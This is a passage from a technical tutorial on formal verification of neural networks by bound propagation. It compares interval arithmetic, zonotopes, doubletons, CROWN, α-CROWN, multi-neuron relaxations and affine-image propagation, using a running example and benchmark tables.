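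Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, is harder because every output depends on every input. Krukowski and colleagues linearize it at the centre of the zonotope and use second derivatives to bound the remainder. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* develops methods for propagating zonotopes through softmax and the dot products inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

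Models of a plant often multiply variables. To multiply x ∈ [−1, 1] by y ∈ [−3, −2], the verifier writes x = e₁ and y = −2.5 + 0.5e₂. The product is −2.5e₁ + 0.5e₁e₂, and replacing e₁e₂ with a new symbol e₃ gives −2.5e₁ + 0.5e₃. Interval arithmetic gives the same range, [−3, 3], but in the affine form the term −2.5e₁ can still cancel against other e₁ terms later in the chain.

With a suitable linear approximation, the error for a smooth function shrinks with the square of the width of the input range, so halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter. For an unstable ReLU, halving both limits only halves μ, although a narrower range may make the ReLU stable and remove the error altogether.

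### How the number of symbols grows

Only unstable ReLUs add symbols, one each, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates. Noise in the system also adds symbols, one per state variable at every time step if it acts on each variable independently. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues add an error term for each neuron because the components of an analog circuit never match their design exactly.

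Each new symbol adds a column to G, and every later linear layer has to multiply that column. In a loop with four state variables, a disturbance on each, and a controller with 100 unstable ReLUs, the zonotope starts with four columns and gains 104 per time step, reaching 1,044 after ten steps.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* gives a running time of O(n²qκ) for propagating a zonotope with q symbols through κ layers of at most n neurons. Evaluating the network at a single point takes O(n²κ). In the worst case, every neuron adds a symbol, so q grows in proportion to the length of the chain, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the running time.

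Wider input ranges also take longer to analyze because they make more ReLUs unstable. For an image classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues report an average of 5 seconds for perturbations of 0.1 per pixel and 17 seconds for 0.3. Loose bounds early in a chain can therefore slow the analysis of later components.

Approximating several operations together can limit the growth. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, study networks that store numbers as small integers, so each neuron rounds its value and then clamps it to a permitted range. Approximating the two operations separately adds two symbols per neuron. Debbas and colleagues enclose the combined function between one pair of parallel lines, which adds only one symbol and gives tighter bounds.

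### Merging symbols

When a zonotope has too many symbols, the verifier can replace it with a larger zonotope that has fewer symbols. This is called order reduction, and the order is the number of symbols divided by the number of variables. A common method, which *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) calls boxing, keeps some columns of G and merges the rest. For each variable, it sums the absolute values of the merged coefficients and uses the total as the coefficient of a new symbol for that variable alone.

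Boxing leaves the range of every variable unchanged at first, but it discards the relations that the merged symbols recorded, so the bound loosens when a later layer combines the variables. Krsmanović and colleagues measure this loosening one step ahead. For a column g and the next linear map M, it is the sum of the entries of |M||g| minus the sum of the entries of |Mg|.

In the running example, the zonotope for (a, b) has the columns (0.5, −0.5) for x, (0.25, 0) for e₁ and (0, 0.25) for e₂. The next map computes s = a + b and d = a − b. Boxing e₁ and e₂ loses nothing because each affects only one variable. For the x column, |M||g| is (1, 1) and |Mg| is (0, 1), so boxing it adds 1 to the radius of s and nothing to that of d. If the verifier boxes all three columns, the range for s grows from [0, 1] to [−1, 2], which is wider than IBP's [0, 2], while the range for d stays at [−1.5, 1.5].

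Absorption stretches the columns that the verifier keeps until they cover the ones it removes. In the same example, (0, 0.25) equals −0.5 times the x column plus 1 times the e₁ column. The verifier can therefore remove e₂ if it multiplies the x column by 1.5 and the e₁ column by 2. The range for s stays [0, 1], but the range for d grows to [−2, 2].

The better method depends on what the next component does with the variables. For each surplus column, RAZeR estimates the loss from boxing and from absorption and chooses the method with the smaller loss. Krsmanović and colleagues tested it on eleven nonlinear systems. It gave tighter results than the best fixed method in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on some systems where it predicted the next map inaccurately, but its result is sound even when the prediction is wrong.

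Frequent boxing brings back the wrapping effect, and a verifier that boxes every column after every step is doing interval arithmetic again. Keeping more columns delays the loss of precision but takes more time. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) covers the extreme case of networks that repeat a computation until the result settles, so the number of steps is not fixed in advance. Its method stores new ReLU errors in a separate box, converts them to symbols before the next linear layer, and merges old symbols to keep the representation small.

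### Doubletons

A doubleton limits the number of columns by design. It describes a set as

x + Cr + Qq,

where x is the centre and the vectors r and q each range over a box. The term Cr records the linear dependence on the chain's input, and Qq holds the accumulated approximation errors. C has one column per input variable, and Q needs no more columns than the current layer has neurons. The description therefore does not keep growing with the length of the chain. Krukowski and colleagues adapted doubletons from rigorous solvers for differential equations.

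A linear layer multiplies x, C and Q by its weight matrix, which is exact. A nonlinear layer adds new errors, which the verifier must combine with the old ones without adding columns. An axis-aligned box around both would bring back the wrapping effect, so the verifier uses a rotated one. It computes the QR decomposition LQ = Q′R, where L is the matrix of the layer's linear approximation, Q′ is orthogonal and R is triangular. It then encloses the old and new errors in a box whose sides are parallel to the columns of Q′.

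In a chain of rotations, the frame turns with the set. Old errors keep their size, and each new error grows only once, when the verifier converts it to the frame. The errors therefore add up from step to step instead of multiplying as they do in IBP.

The matrix operations for doubletons take O(n³) time, where n is the width of the largest hidden layer. Krukowski and colleagues found this unacceptably slow even for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, doubletons and affine forms gave nearly identical bounds, and affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks, so they recommend it. Doubletons are better suited to a long loop through a small network, where n³ is manageable and affine forms would accumulate many symbols.

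### Richer sets

Constrained zonotopes add linear conditions on the noise symbols. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output y, Debbas and colleagues add y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which remove the parts of the parallelogram below the graph. In the running example, these conditions make the ranges for both s and d exact. However, the verifier must solve a linear program to find each limit, whereas for an ordinary zonotope it only adds up absolute values.

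Star sets are similar. They replace the fixed range [−1, 1] for each symbol with any set of linear constraints on the coefficients.

Hybrid zonotopes add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, which lets them represent both pieces of a ReLU exactly. The number of combinations of their values can grow exponentially, so Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of these symbols. They rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle that encloses each ReLU's graph and approximate some of these ReLUs to stay within the limit.

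Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of symbols, so they can describe curved and non-convex sets. In the multiplication example above, they would keep the term 0.5e₁e₂ instead of replacing it with a new symbol.

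## Tracing linear bounds back to the input

Affine forms enclose a ReLU between two parallel lines, so its upper and lower bounds share one slope. Other methods give each quantity a lower and an upper linear bound with separate slopes. These methods usually work backwards, rewriting the bound on the chain's output layer by layer until it depends only on the chain's input. Boetius and colleagues note that, like affine forms, these methods add no error in a composition of linear functions.

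The two best-known versions are DeepPoly and CROWN. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the two as the same analysis. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, builds on a refinement of CROWN called α-CROWN.

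### Two lines for each ReLU

A linear relaxation encloses a nonlinear function between two linear ones over a given range. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], it is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), as in the affine form. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, and any α from 0 to 1 is sound because αz never exceeds ReLU(z). When α equals λ, the slope of the upper line, the two lines are parallel and bound the parallelogram from the previous section. A stable ReLU needs no relaxation because it is already linear on [l, u].

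The area between the lines is (u − l)/2 times (1 − α)u − αl. This is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly and CROWN set α to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. For an input in [−1, 3], the area is 2 with α = 1, compared with 3 for the parallelogram and 6 with α = 0. With this choice of α, Zhang and colleagues could certify perturbations up to 26% larger than with an earlier method that requires parallel lines.

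CROWN also covers smooth functions such as tanh. For positive inputs, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it and the line joining its endpoints lies below. For negative inputs, the tangent lies below and the line joining the endpoints lies above. If the range contains both signs, the upper line passes through the left endpoint of the graph and is tangent to the graph at a positive input, which the verifier finds by solving an equation. If that input is greater than u, the upper line is the line joining the endpoints instead.

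### Back-substitution step by step

To find an upper bound on an output y, the verifier starts with y itself and moves towards the input. It repeats two steps:

1. At a linear layer h = Wg + b, it replaces h with Wg + b. A bound y ≤ Ah + k becomes y ≤ AWg + Ab + k, with no loss of precision.
2. At a ReLU layer, it replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line. A neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line, because y is largest when that neuron is smallest.

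For a lower bound on y, the choice of lines is reversed. Either way, the verifier ends with a linear bound in terms of the input, such as y ≤ p·x + q. It then concretizes this bound by taking the largest value of p·x + q over the input box, as for a single linear layer. For a box with centre μ and radius r, the result is p·μ + |p|·r + q.

In the running example, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so

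αx ≤ a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and −αx ≤ b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

For s = a + b, both coefficients are positive. The upper lines add up to 1 and the lower lines to 0, so s ∈ [0, 1]. This interval is exact whenever both ReLUs use the same α.

For d = a − b, the upper bound uses the upper line for a and the lower line for b:

d ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) + αx = (0.5 + α)x + 0.5.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 + α. Similarly, d ≥ (0.5 + α)x − 0.5, which is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −1 − α. The range is [−1, 1] with α = 0, which is exact, and [−2, 2] with α = 1. With α = 0, this method therefore finds the exact ranges of both s and d, whereas interval arithmetic was exact only for d, and affine forms with slope λ were exact only for s.

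The same procedure works when a quantity reaches the output along several paths. In a control loop, for example, the state enters both the controller and the plant. The verifier adds the coefficients from all paths before it continues backwards. LeCates and Wu ensure this by processing a node only after every node that depends on it. In the earlier loop with x′ = x + u and u = −0.5x, the coefficient of x is 1 through the plant and −0.5 through the controller. The total is 0.5, so the range halves at every step.

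LeCates and Wu also add the property as a final linear layer, much as Gowal and colleagues merge it with the last layer for interval bounds.

### Optimizing the slopes

The best slope depends on what later components do with a neuron's output. Suppose that component 1 also passes on x itself, as a control loop does with its state, and the next component computes a − x or d − x. The ranges from back-substitution are then:

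| Quantity | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| d | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| a − x | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| d − x | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 1] | 0 |

The best slope α is 0 for d, 1 for a − x and 0.5 for d − x. Choosing α by area doesn't help here, because the area is 1 for every α. Descriptions of DeepPoly differ on how to break this tie. The rule in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) selects α = 1, which gives [−2, 2] for d. The rule in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues) selects α = 0, which gives the exact range.

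α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound on the output, the verifier looks for

the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α).

The closed formula above gives the inner minimum. To find the outer maximum, the verifier computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. In the running example, the lower limit of d is −1 − α, which rises by 1 for every unit that α falls. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.5, the search reaches 0.5 and then 0, where it stays.

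Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Each step repeats the backward analysis, so *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* gives the computation for T steps as T full backward passes. DeepPoly is the case T = 0. LeCates and Wu start from CROWN's slopes and take 20 steps in their experiments.

Only the lower line of a ReLU has a free slope, but this slope can also affect the upper bound of the output. For example, if d = a − b, the upper bound of d depends on the slope of b's lower line. LeCates and Wu optimize the two output bounds in separate runs with separate slopes, because using the same slopes for both often gives looser bounds.

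### Forward and backward propagation

A verifier can also work forward from the input, giving each quantity a symbolic interval, which is a pair of lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the chain's input. In an example by Kern and colleagues, two neurons have the upper bounds 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The next neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 0.5. The x₂ terms cancel, so its upper bound is x₁ + 1.5. The neuron therefore cannot exceed 2.5, whereas interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 3.5.

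Forward propagation preserves dependence on the input variables but can lose dependence on the neurons in between. The earlier example of a third component that computes s − d = 2b shows how. With α = 0, the symbolic intervals are

0 ≤ s ≤ 1 and 0.5x − 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

The forward lower bound on s − d is 0 − (0.5x + 0.5), which falls to −1 at x = 1. This bound uses the lower line of a to bound s and the upper line of a to bound d, as though a could take two values at once. The forward range is [−1, 2].

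Back-substitution first rewrites s − d as 2b. This cancels the neuron a before the verifier has to choose a line for it, and gives the exact range, [0, 2]. In general, a backward pass adds up all of a neuron's effects on the output and then chooses one line for it.

Kern and colleagues reduce the loss of precision in forward propagation by treating some neurons as new variables. If a is such a variable, the lower bound on s and the upper bound on d are both a, so their difference is 0 and the range for s − d is again [0, 2]. The verifier stores the bounds on a in terms of x and substitutes them at the end. But each new variable adds a coefficient to every later bound. It also stands in for the earlier variables it depends on, so those have fewer chances to cancel. The verifier must therefore choose which neurons to treat this way.

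Affine forms avoid the same loss through their shared noise symbols, but only with parallel lines.

### Bounds on the neurons in between

The relaxation of a ReLU depends on l and u, the limits on its input, so the verifier needs these limits for every unstable ReLU before it can bound the output by back-substitution. It can find them by treating each of these inputs as an output and running a backward pass from there. It works forward from the first layer because each pass uses the limits for all earlier ReLUs.

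These intermediate passes usually require far more computation than the final one. For example, a network might have 100 inputs, ten ReLU layers of 100 neurons each, and one output. If every neuron needs its own limits, the pass from layer k multiplies k − 1 pairs of 100 × 100 matrices. The passes from all ten layers then take 45 million multiplications in total, while the final pass from the single output takes 100,000. Finding both lower and upper limits doubles each figure.

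The intermediate total grows with the square of the depth, as Kern and colleagues point out, and reaches 190 million multiplications with twenty layers. Analysing a long chain as one model therefore takes much more computation than analysing its components separately. Forward propagation avoids the repeated passes. If the network has four inputs, each symbolic bound has four coefficients and a constant, and the forward method needs only a few percent as many multiplications.

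Interval arithmetic can supply some of the limits. LeCates and Wu first propagate a box through the whole network, then run backward passes only for neurons that remain unstable under the resulting limits. A stable ReLU already has an exact relaxation, so tighter limits on its input would not improve the relaxation. The first linear layer needs no backward pass either, because interval arithmetic is exact there.

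CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes all intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and runs only the final backward pass. Suppose a third component in the running example computes r = ReLU(s − 1.5). Interval arithmetic gives s ∈ [0, 2], so this ReLU appears unstable, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. Its upper line is 0.25s, and since back-substitution gives s ≤ 1, the upper bound on r is 0.25. An intermediate backward pass would show that s − 1.5 is at most −0.5, so the ReLU is inactive and r is exactly zero.

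In α-CROWN, the intermediate passes can have their own slopes. LeCates and Wu give a ReLU a separate slope for each pass that crosses it and adjust all the slopes together to tighten the final output bound. This adjustment can loosen some intermediate bounds, which may make more ReLUs unstable. To prevent this, the verifier keeps the tightest bounds found so far and uses them in later steps.

### The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

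Even the best slopes leave the bounds somewhat loose. The tightest convex enclosure of one ReLU's graph is a triangle, given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ λ(z − l), where y is the output. A verifier can solve one linear program containing the triangles for all ReLUs. Any lower line αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same l and u.

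Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe this as a barrier for all fast methods that relax each ReLU as a function of its own input alone. In the running example, d − x is always zero, but the best slopes only bound it to [−0.5, 0.5]. At x = 0, the triangle for a allows any value from 0 to 0.5, and so does the triangle for b. The linear program therefore includes the point a = 0.5, b = 0, although both are actually zero. No choice of slopes can exclude this point, because it satisfies every condition on each neuron separately.

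The barrier applies when the intermediate limits l and u are fixed. α-CROWN can do better than a linear program that uses fixed limits because it can also tighten them.

Splitting unstable ReLUs into on and off cases removes the relaxation error, but back-substitution may still fail to complete the proof. When both ReLUs are on, a = x and b = −x, so d − x = x, which ranges over [−1, 1] on the input box. The conditions x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 leave only x = 0, but plain back-substitution does not use them when it evaluates the final bound. Xu and colleagues therefore check such cases with a linear program, which they run as rarely as possible because it is slow.

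Another approach still relaxes one ReLU at a time but uses the separate variables that feed into it. Take y = ReLU(p + q − 1), with p and q both in [0, 1]. The triangle uses only the sum and gives y ≤ 0.5(p + q), which allows y = 0.5 at p = 1 and q = 0. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the tightest convex relaxation in terms of p and q, which requires y ≤ p and y ≤ q, so y must be zero at that point. With n variables there can be exponentially many such conditions, but their algorithm finds the most violated one in time proportional to n. In their experiments, a fast method that uses these conditions verified more cases than the linear program with triangles.

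### Relating a few neurons at a time

A multi-neuron relaxation adds linear conditions that involve several ReLUs. In the running example, the single condition a − b = x would make d − x zero. Finding such conditions for every group of neurons takes too long in a large network, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) selects only two or three neurons at a time.

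Their method first runs DeepPoly and scores the unstable neurons by how much they appear to loosen the output bound. It takes the highest-scoring neurons from one layer and considers sums and differences of their relaxation errors. For a and b, using the slope 0.5 of their upper lines, one such difference is

(a − 0.5x) − (b + 0.5x) = a − b − x.

The verifier then looks for the smallest t for which it can prove a − b − x ≤ t. It splits the chosen ReLUs into their on and off cases, bounds the expression in each case, and keeps the largest result. If only a is on, the expression is x − 0 − x = 0, and if only b is on, it is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The other two cases contain only x = 0, where the expression is also zero. So t = 0, and the opposite difference gives the matching lower bound. The verifier adds both bounds to a linear program, whose solution shows that d − x is zero.

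In an example by Shmuel and Katz, the property to prove is that a small network's output is never negative. DeepPoly gives the range [−0.15, 40.1], which is not enough to prove it. The method selects two ReLUs, derives eight conditions and tightens the range to [0.1, 26.1]. The small increase in the lower limit proves the property. The new upper limit can be derived without multi-neuron conditions, because the last layer subtracts multiples of the two ReLU outputs from 26.1 and neither output can be negative. Applying the method to nearly all unstable neurons requires twelve conditions and gives the same range.

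The number of sums and differences grows quickly with the size of the group, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz also use the method only once, before the verifier splits the problem into cases, because repeating it for every case would take too long. Their verifier solved 301 of 344 test problems this way, compared with 202 using DeepPoly alone and 94 when it related nearly all unstable neurons.

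### Affine-image propagation

Affine-image propagation instead reduces the set of points for which a relaxation must be valid. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible ReLU inputs in a larger set, and functional loss comes from linear bounds that do not fit the ReLUs as closely as possible over that set. With the best slopes, α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, but its bounds must hold at every point of the box, including combinations of ReLU inputs that cannot occur.

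The difference is large when the allowed inputs form a ball, which limits the overall length of a perturbation instead of the change in each variable. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in a disc of radius 1 and the output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The largest output is √2, or about 1.41. Each variable ranges over [−1, 1], so the usual upper lines add up to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches about 1.71 on the disc. A bound that has to hold only on the disc can replace the constant 1 with √2/2, or about 0.71, which lowers its maximum to exactly √2.

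SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) computes such constants for ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. ("SDP" stands for semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming.) Weight matrices usually rotate and stretch these ellipsoids, so the method has to enclose the result in a new axis-parallel one, which is another instance of the wrapping effect. For example, if an ellipse extends 10 units from its centre along the diagonal of the plane and 1 unit across it, SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle of radius 10, which is ten times too wide across the diagonal.

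Affine-image propagation avoids this enlargement by describing the ReLU inputs as Wx + b, with x still restricted to the ellipsoid from the previous layer. For each ReLU layer, the verifier looks for a bound of the form

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h

that holds on this set, where c holds the coefficients from later layers. It optimizes the slopes g together with the parameters that determine the constant h, then substitutes z = Wx + b and continues backwards as usual. Finding the best h would require a large semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a simpler sufficient condition that a graphics processor can check quickly, which keeps the bound sound but can make it looser.

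The method raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best existing methods on five image classifiers trained without limits on their sensitivity to input changes. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 3 for α-CROWN. In these experiments, Chiu and colleagues used the affine-image description only at the first layer, where it is exact.

The gain depends on the shape of the input set and on the quantity being bounded. For d − x in the running example, the formula for h gives [−0.5, 0.5], the same as α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues extend the method to other input sets, including boxes, but their main experiments use balls. They describe existing bound propagation as already highly effective for boxes, so a component that receives a box from the previous one may benefit much less.

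## Choosing a method by measured width and running time

The methods of the last three sections give the following ranges for the running example. The last column shows the range of d − x, which a later component might compute from the chain's output and input.

| Method | s | d | d − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| Affine forms, slope λ | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
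| Both, intersected | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Back-substitution, α = 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Back-substitution, α = 1 | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Back-substitution, best α for each output | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Two-neuron conditions | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| Exact range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 |

Interval arithmetic is usually, but not always, the loosest method. LeCates and Wu test their program, Luna, by checking that back-substitution gives bounds at least as tight as interval arithmetic on every test instance, but this property does not hold for every network. In the running example, Luna's rule for choosing slopes picks α = 1, and back-substitution alone then gives a range for d twice as wide as the interval one.

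### Work and memory per layer

The next table gives the number of multiplications for a chain of fully connected layers with n neurons each and n₀ inputs. The example column is for the tenth layer with n = 100 and n₀ = 4, assuming half of the 900 earlier ReLUs are unstable.

| Method | Multiplications at layer k | Example | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2n² | 20,000 | 2n |
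| Symbolic intervals, forward | 2(n₀ + 1)n² | 100,000 | 2(n₀ + 1)n |
| Affine forms with q symbols | (q + 1)n² | 4.6 million | (q + 1)n |
| Doubletons | order of n³ | a few million | about (n₀ + n)n |
| Back-substitution for all neurons | 2(k − 1)n³ | 18 million | limits for all earlier layers, plus 2n² coefficients |
| α-CROWN, 20 steps | 20 times the row above | 360 million | the same, plus slopes and data for gradients |

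These counts overstate the differences in running time. Back-substitution needs a pass only for neurons that are still unstable after interval arithmetic, convolutional layers have far fewer weights than fully connected ones, and a graphics processor carries out many multiplications at once.

### Three methods on one decoder

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* compares interval arithmetic, DeepPoly and α-CROWN on one task. An encoder network turns a small colour photograph into radio symbols, the radio channel disturbs them, and a decoder network reconstructs the image. The verifier bounds the decoder's mean absolute error, which is the average difference per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound above 1 is useless because the error cannot exceed 1.

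The largest decoder has five layers and 143,400 parameters, and it takes 256 complex symbols (512 real numbers) as input. Ten images at five noise levels give 50 cases. For each case, the verifier tries to prove seven error limits, ranging from 0.25 to 0.40, which makes 350 queries.

The channel adds noise and rotates all symbols by the same unknown angle of up to 10 degrees. The experiment models the rotation in two ways. The first gives each symbol its own range, as if every symbol could rotate by a different angle. The second uses a linear layer in front of the decoder to compute all the rotated symbols from one shared rotation.

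| Method | Proofs with separate ranges | Proofs with a shared rotation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 | not reported |
| DeepPoly | 19 of 350 | 192 of 350 | about 0.10 s |
| α-CROWN | 19 of 350 | 192 of 350 | about 0.11 s |

The shared rotation increased the number of proofs tenfold, while optimizing the slopes added none. Interval arithmetic cannot benefit from the shared rotation, because it encloses the rotated symbols in a box before they reach the decoder.

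The two running times are close because α-CROWN stops as soon as its bound meets the error limit. Its first pass is equivalent to DeepPoly, and this pass already met every limit that α-CROWN proved, so 0.11 seconds is not the running time of a full optimization. The bounds may also differ even though the counts are equal, because the error limits are 0.025 apart and a slightly tighter bound may not reach the next one.

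All these proofs are for a decoder trained further to lower its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can increase the distance between two inputs. This training reduced an upper estimate of the constant from 215.6 to 25.5. Before it, α-CROWN proved none of the queries, and DeepPoly's error bound was above 1 at every noise level, even without rotation. Afterwards, the bound without rotation ranged from 0.85 at the strongest noise to 0.08 at the weakest. Image reconstruction quality fell by 2 decibels, more than for the smaller decoders.

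The smallest decoder, with 7,700 parameters, already had a bound of about 0.10 at the weakest noise, and the extra training did not improve it. Such training helps when the network amplifies its input too much, but does little when most of the bound's width comes from the input set itself.

### Width and time on the contest benchmarks

LeCates and Wu report bound widths for many more networks, but the two programs they compare, Luna (written in C++) and auto_LiRPA (the Python library that α,β-CROWN uses), both run α-CROWN. Each program has up to 300 seconds per instance. The table below gives results on ordinary processors for 5 of their 11 benchmarks from the 2025 contest, with Luna's figure first in each cell.

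| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average width | Average time (s) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 867 / 883 | 1.4 / 6.2 | 184 / 184 |
| LinearizeNN, approximated controllers | 203,000 | 4 | 43.4 / 48.5 | 3.0 / 6.6 | 60 / 60 |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 0.5 / 5.1 | 1,046 / 1,046 |
| Metaroom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 100 / 95 |
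| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 4.63 / 4.62 | 45 / 137 | 170 / 100 |

Two programs that implement the same method can differ by about 10% in the width of their bounds and by a factor of three or more in running time. On small networks, most of the running time is startup, which takes about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. A graphics processor helps only when the network is large enough. Using one cut Luna's average running time from 45 to 13 seconds on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 1.4 to 3.9 seconds on ACAS Xu.

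The averages cover only instances that both programs finished, so they can leave out the hardest cases. On Metaroom, auto_LiRPA timed out on five of the 100 instances. It finished all 100 with a graphics processor, and with those five included, Luna's average width rose from 0.16 to 12.78. If the other 95 widths stayed about the same, the five average about 250.

Averages can also hide differences on the properties that are hardest to decide. On ACAS Xu, the two programs give nearly identical widths above about 1 but differ more below that, which hardly affects an average of 867. The narrower bounds are for two properties about close encounters, where the correct advice must beat the alternatives by a small margin. LeCates and Wu suggest that the optimization has little slope to follow there, so small differences between the programs lead to different results.

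The experiment counts an instance as finished when the program returns bounds, whether or not they prove the property, so it does not show how many more properties the tighter bounds prove. A wider range can even prove a property that a narrower one does not. For example, [−50, 9] proves y ≤ 10, but [0, 12] does not, although it is about a fifth as wide. For a one-sided property, it is better to compare the limits on that side.

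### Share of properties proved

Chiu and colleagues measure verified (also called certified) accuracy for perturbations within a ball. The methods they compare include β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, and a simple method that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. A search for perturbations that cause misclassification gives an upper limit on the verified accuracy that any sound verifier could prove.

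| Network | Upper limit | Lipschitz product | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, small constant | 50.5% | 29% (0.02 s) | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 39% (49 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional, small constant | 84% | 77% (1.0 s) | 0% (8.2 s) | 0% (150 s) | 82.5% (5.1 s) | 82.5% (7.4 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, large constant | 98% | 0% (0.4 s) | 3% (2.3 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
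| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, large constant | 63.5% | 0% (0.4 s) | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |

The Lipschitz product proved more than α-CROWN on all nine networks with small constants, but nothing on the five with large ones. α-CROWN does badly here because its relaxations must hold over a whole box. In n dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Inputs that form a box don't cause this looseness at the first layer, so the table doesn't show how well α-CROWN performs on them.

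Branch and bound can make up for some of this looseness, but takes far longer. β-CROWN averaged 150 seconds per image, which was the limit, so it timed out on every image and proved none of them. On the same network, affine-image propagation proved 82.5% of the images in 5 seconds without splitting.

Verified accuracy depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. Chiu and colleagues plot the lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes, averaged over 20 images. The methods give similar bounds for small perturbations, but α-CROWN's bound falls much faster as the perturbation grows. A test at a single perturbation size can therefore make two methods look almost equal or very different.

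### Comparing bounds with sampled outputs

The most direct comparison of intervals with affine forms is the older one by Krukowski and colleagues. They run a network on 1,000 random inputs from a box and use the smallest box around the outputs as a reference. For each method, they compute the width of the widest output range and average it over several inputs. They test convolutional networks on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on Digits (8 × 8 images).

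Affine forms gave ranges close to the sampled ones, including on the medium and large MNIST networks. Intervals gave much wider ranges, often reaching a width of 1 even for moderate perturbations. Since the outputs are class probabilities, a range that wide includes every possible value. Doubletons did as well as affine forms but were too slow for most of these networks.

Training with interval bounds reduced the gap between the methods. On Digits, the gap generally shrank as the training perturbation grew, although large perturbations made it harder to reach satisfactory accuracy.

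Most of the test inputs are blends of two images near the boundary between two classes, where the network is least certain. Krukowski and colleagues found the same ordering in another test, on Digits and SVHN, in which they set half of each image's pixels to zero. Neither test shows how wide the ranges are for ordinary images. The results are also plotted as curves on a logarithmic scale, which makes a twofold difference look small.

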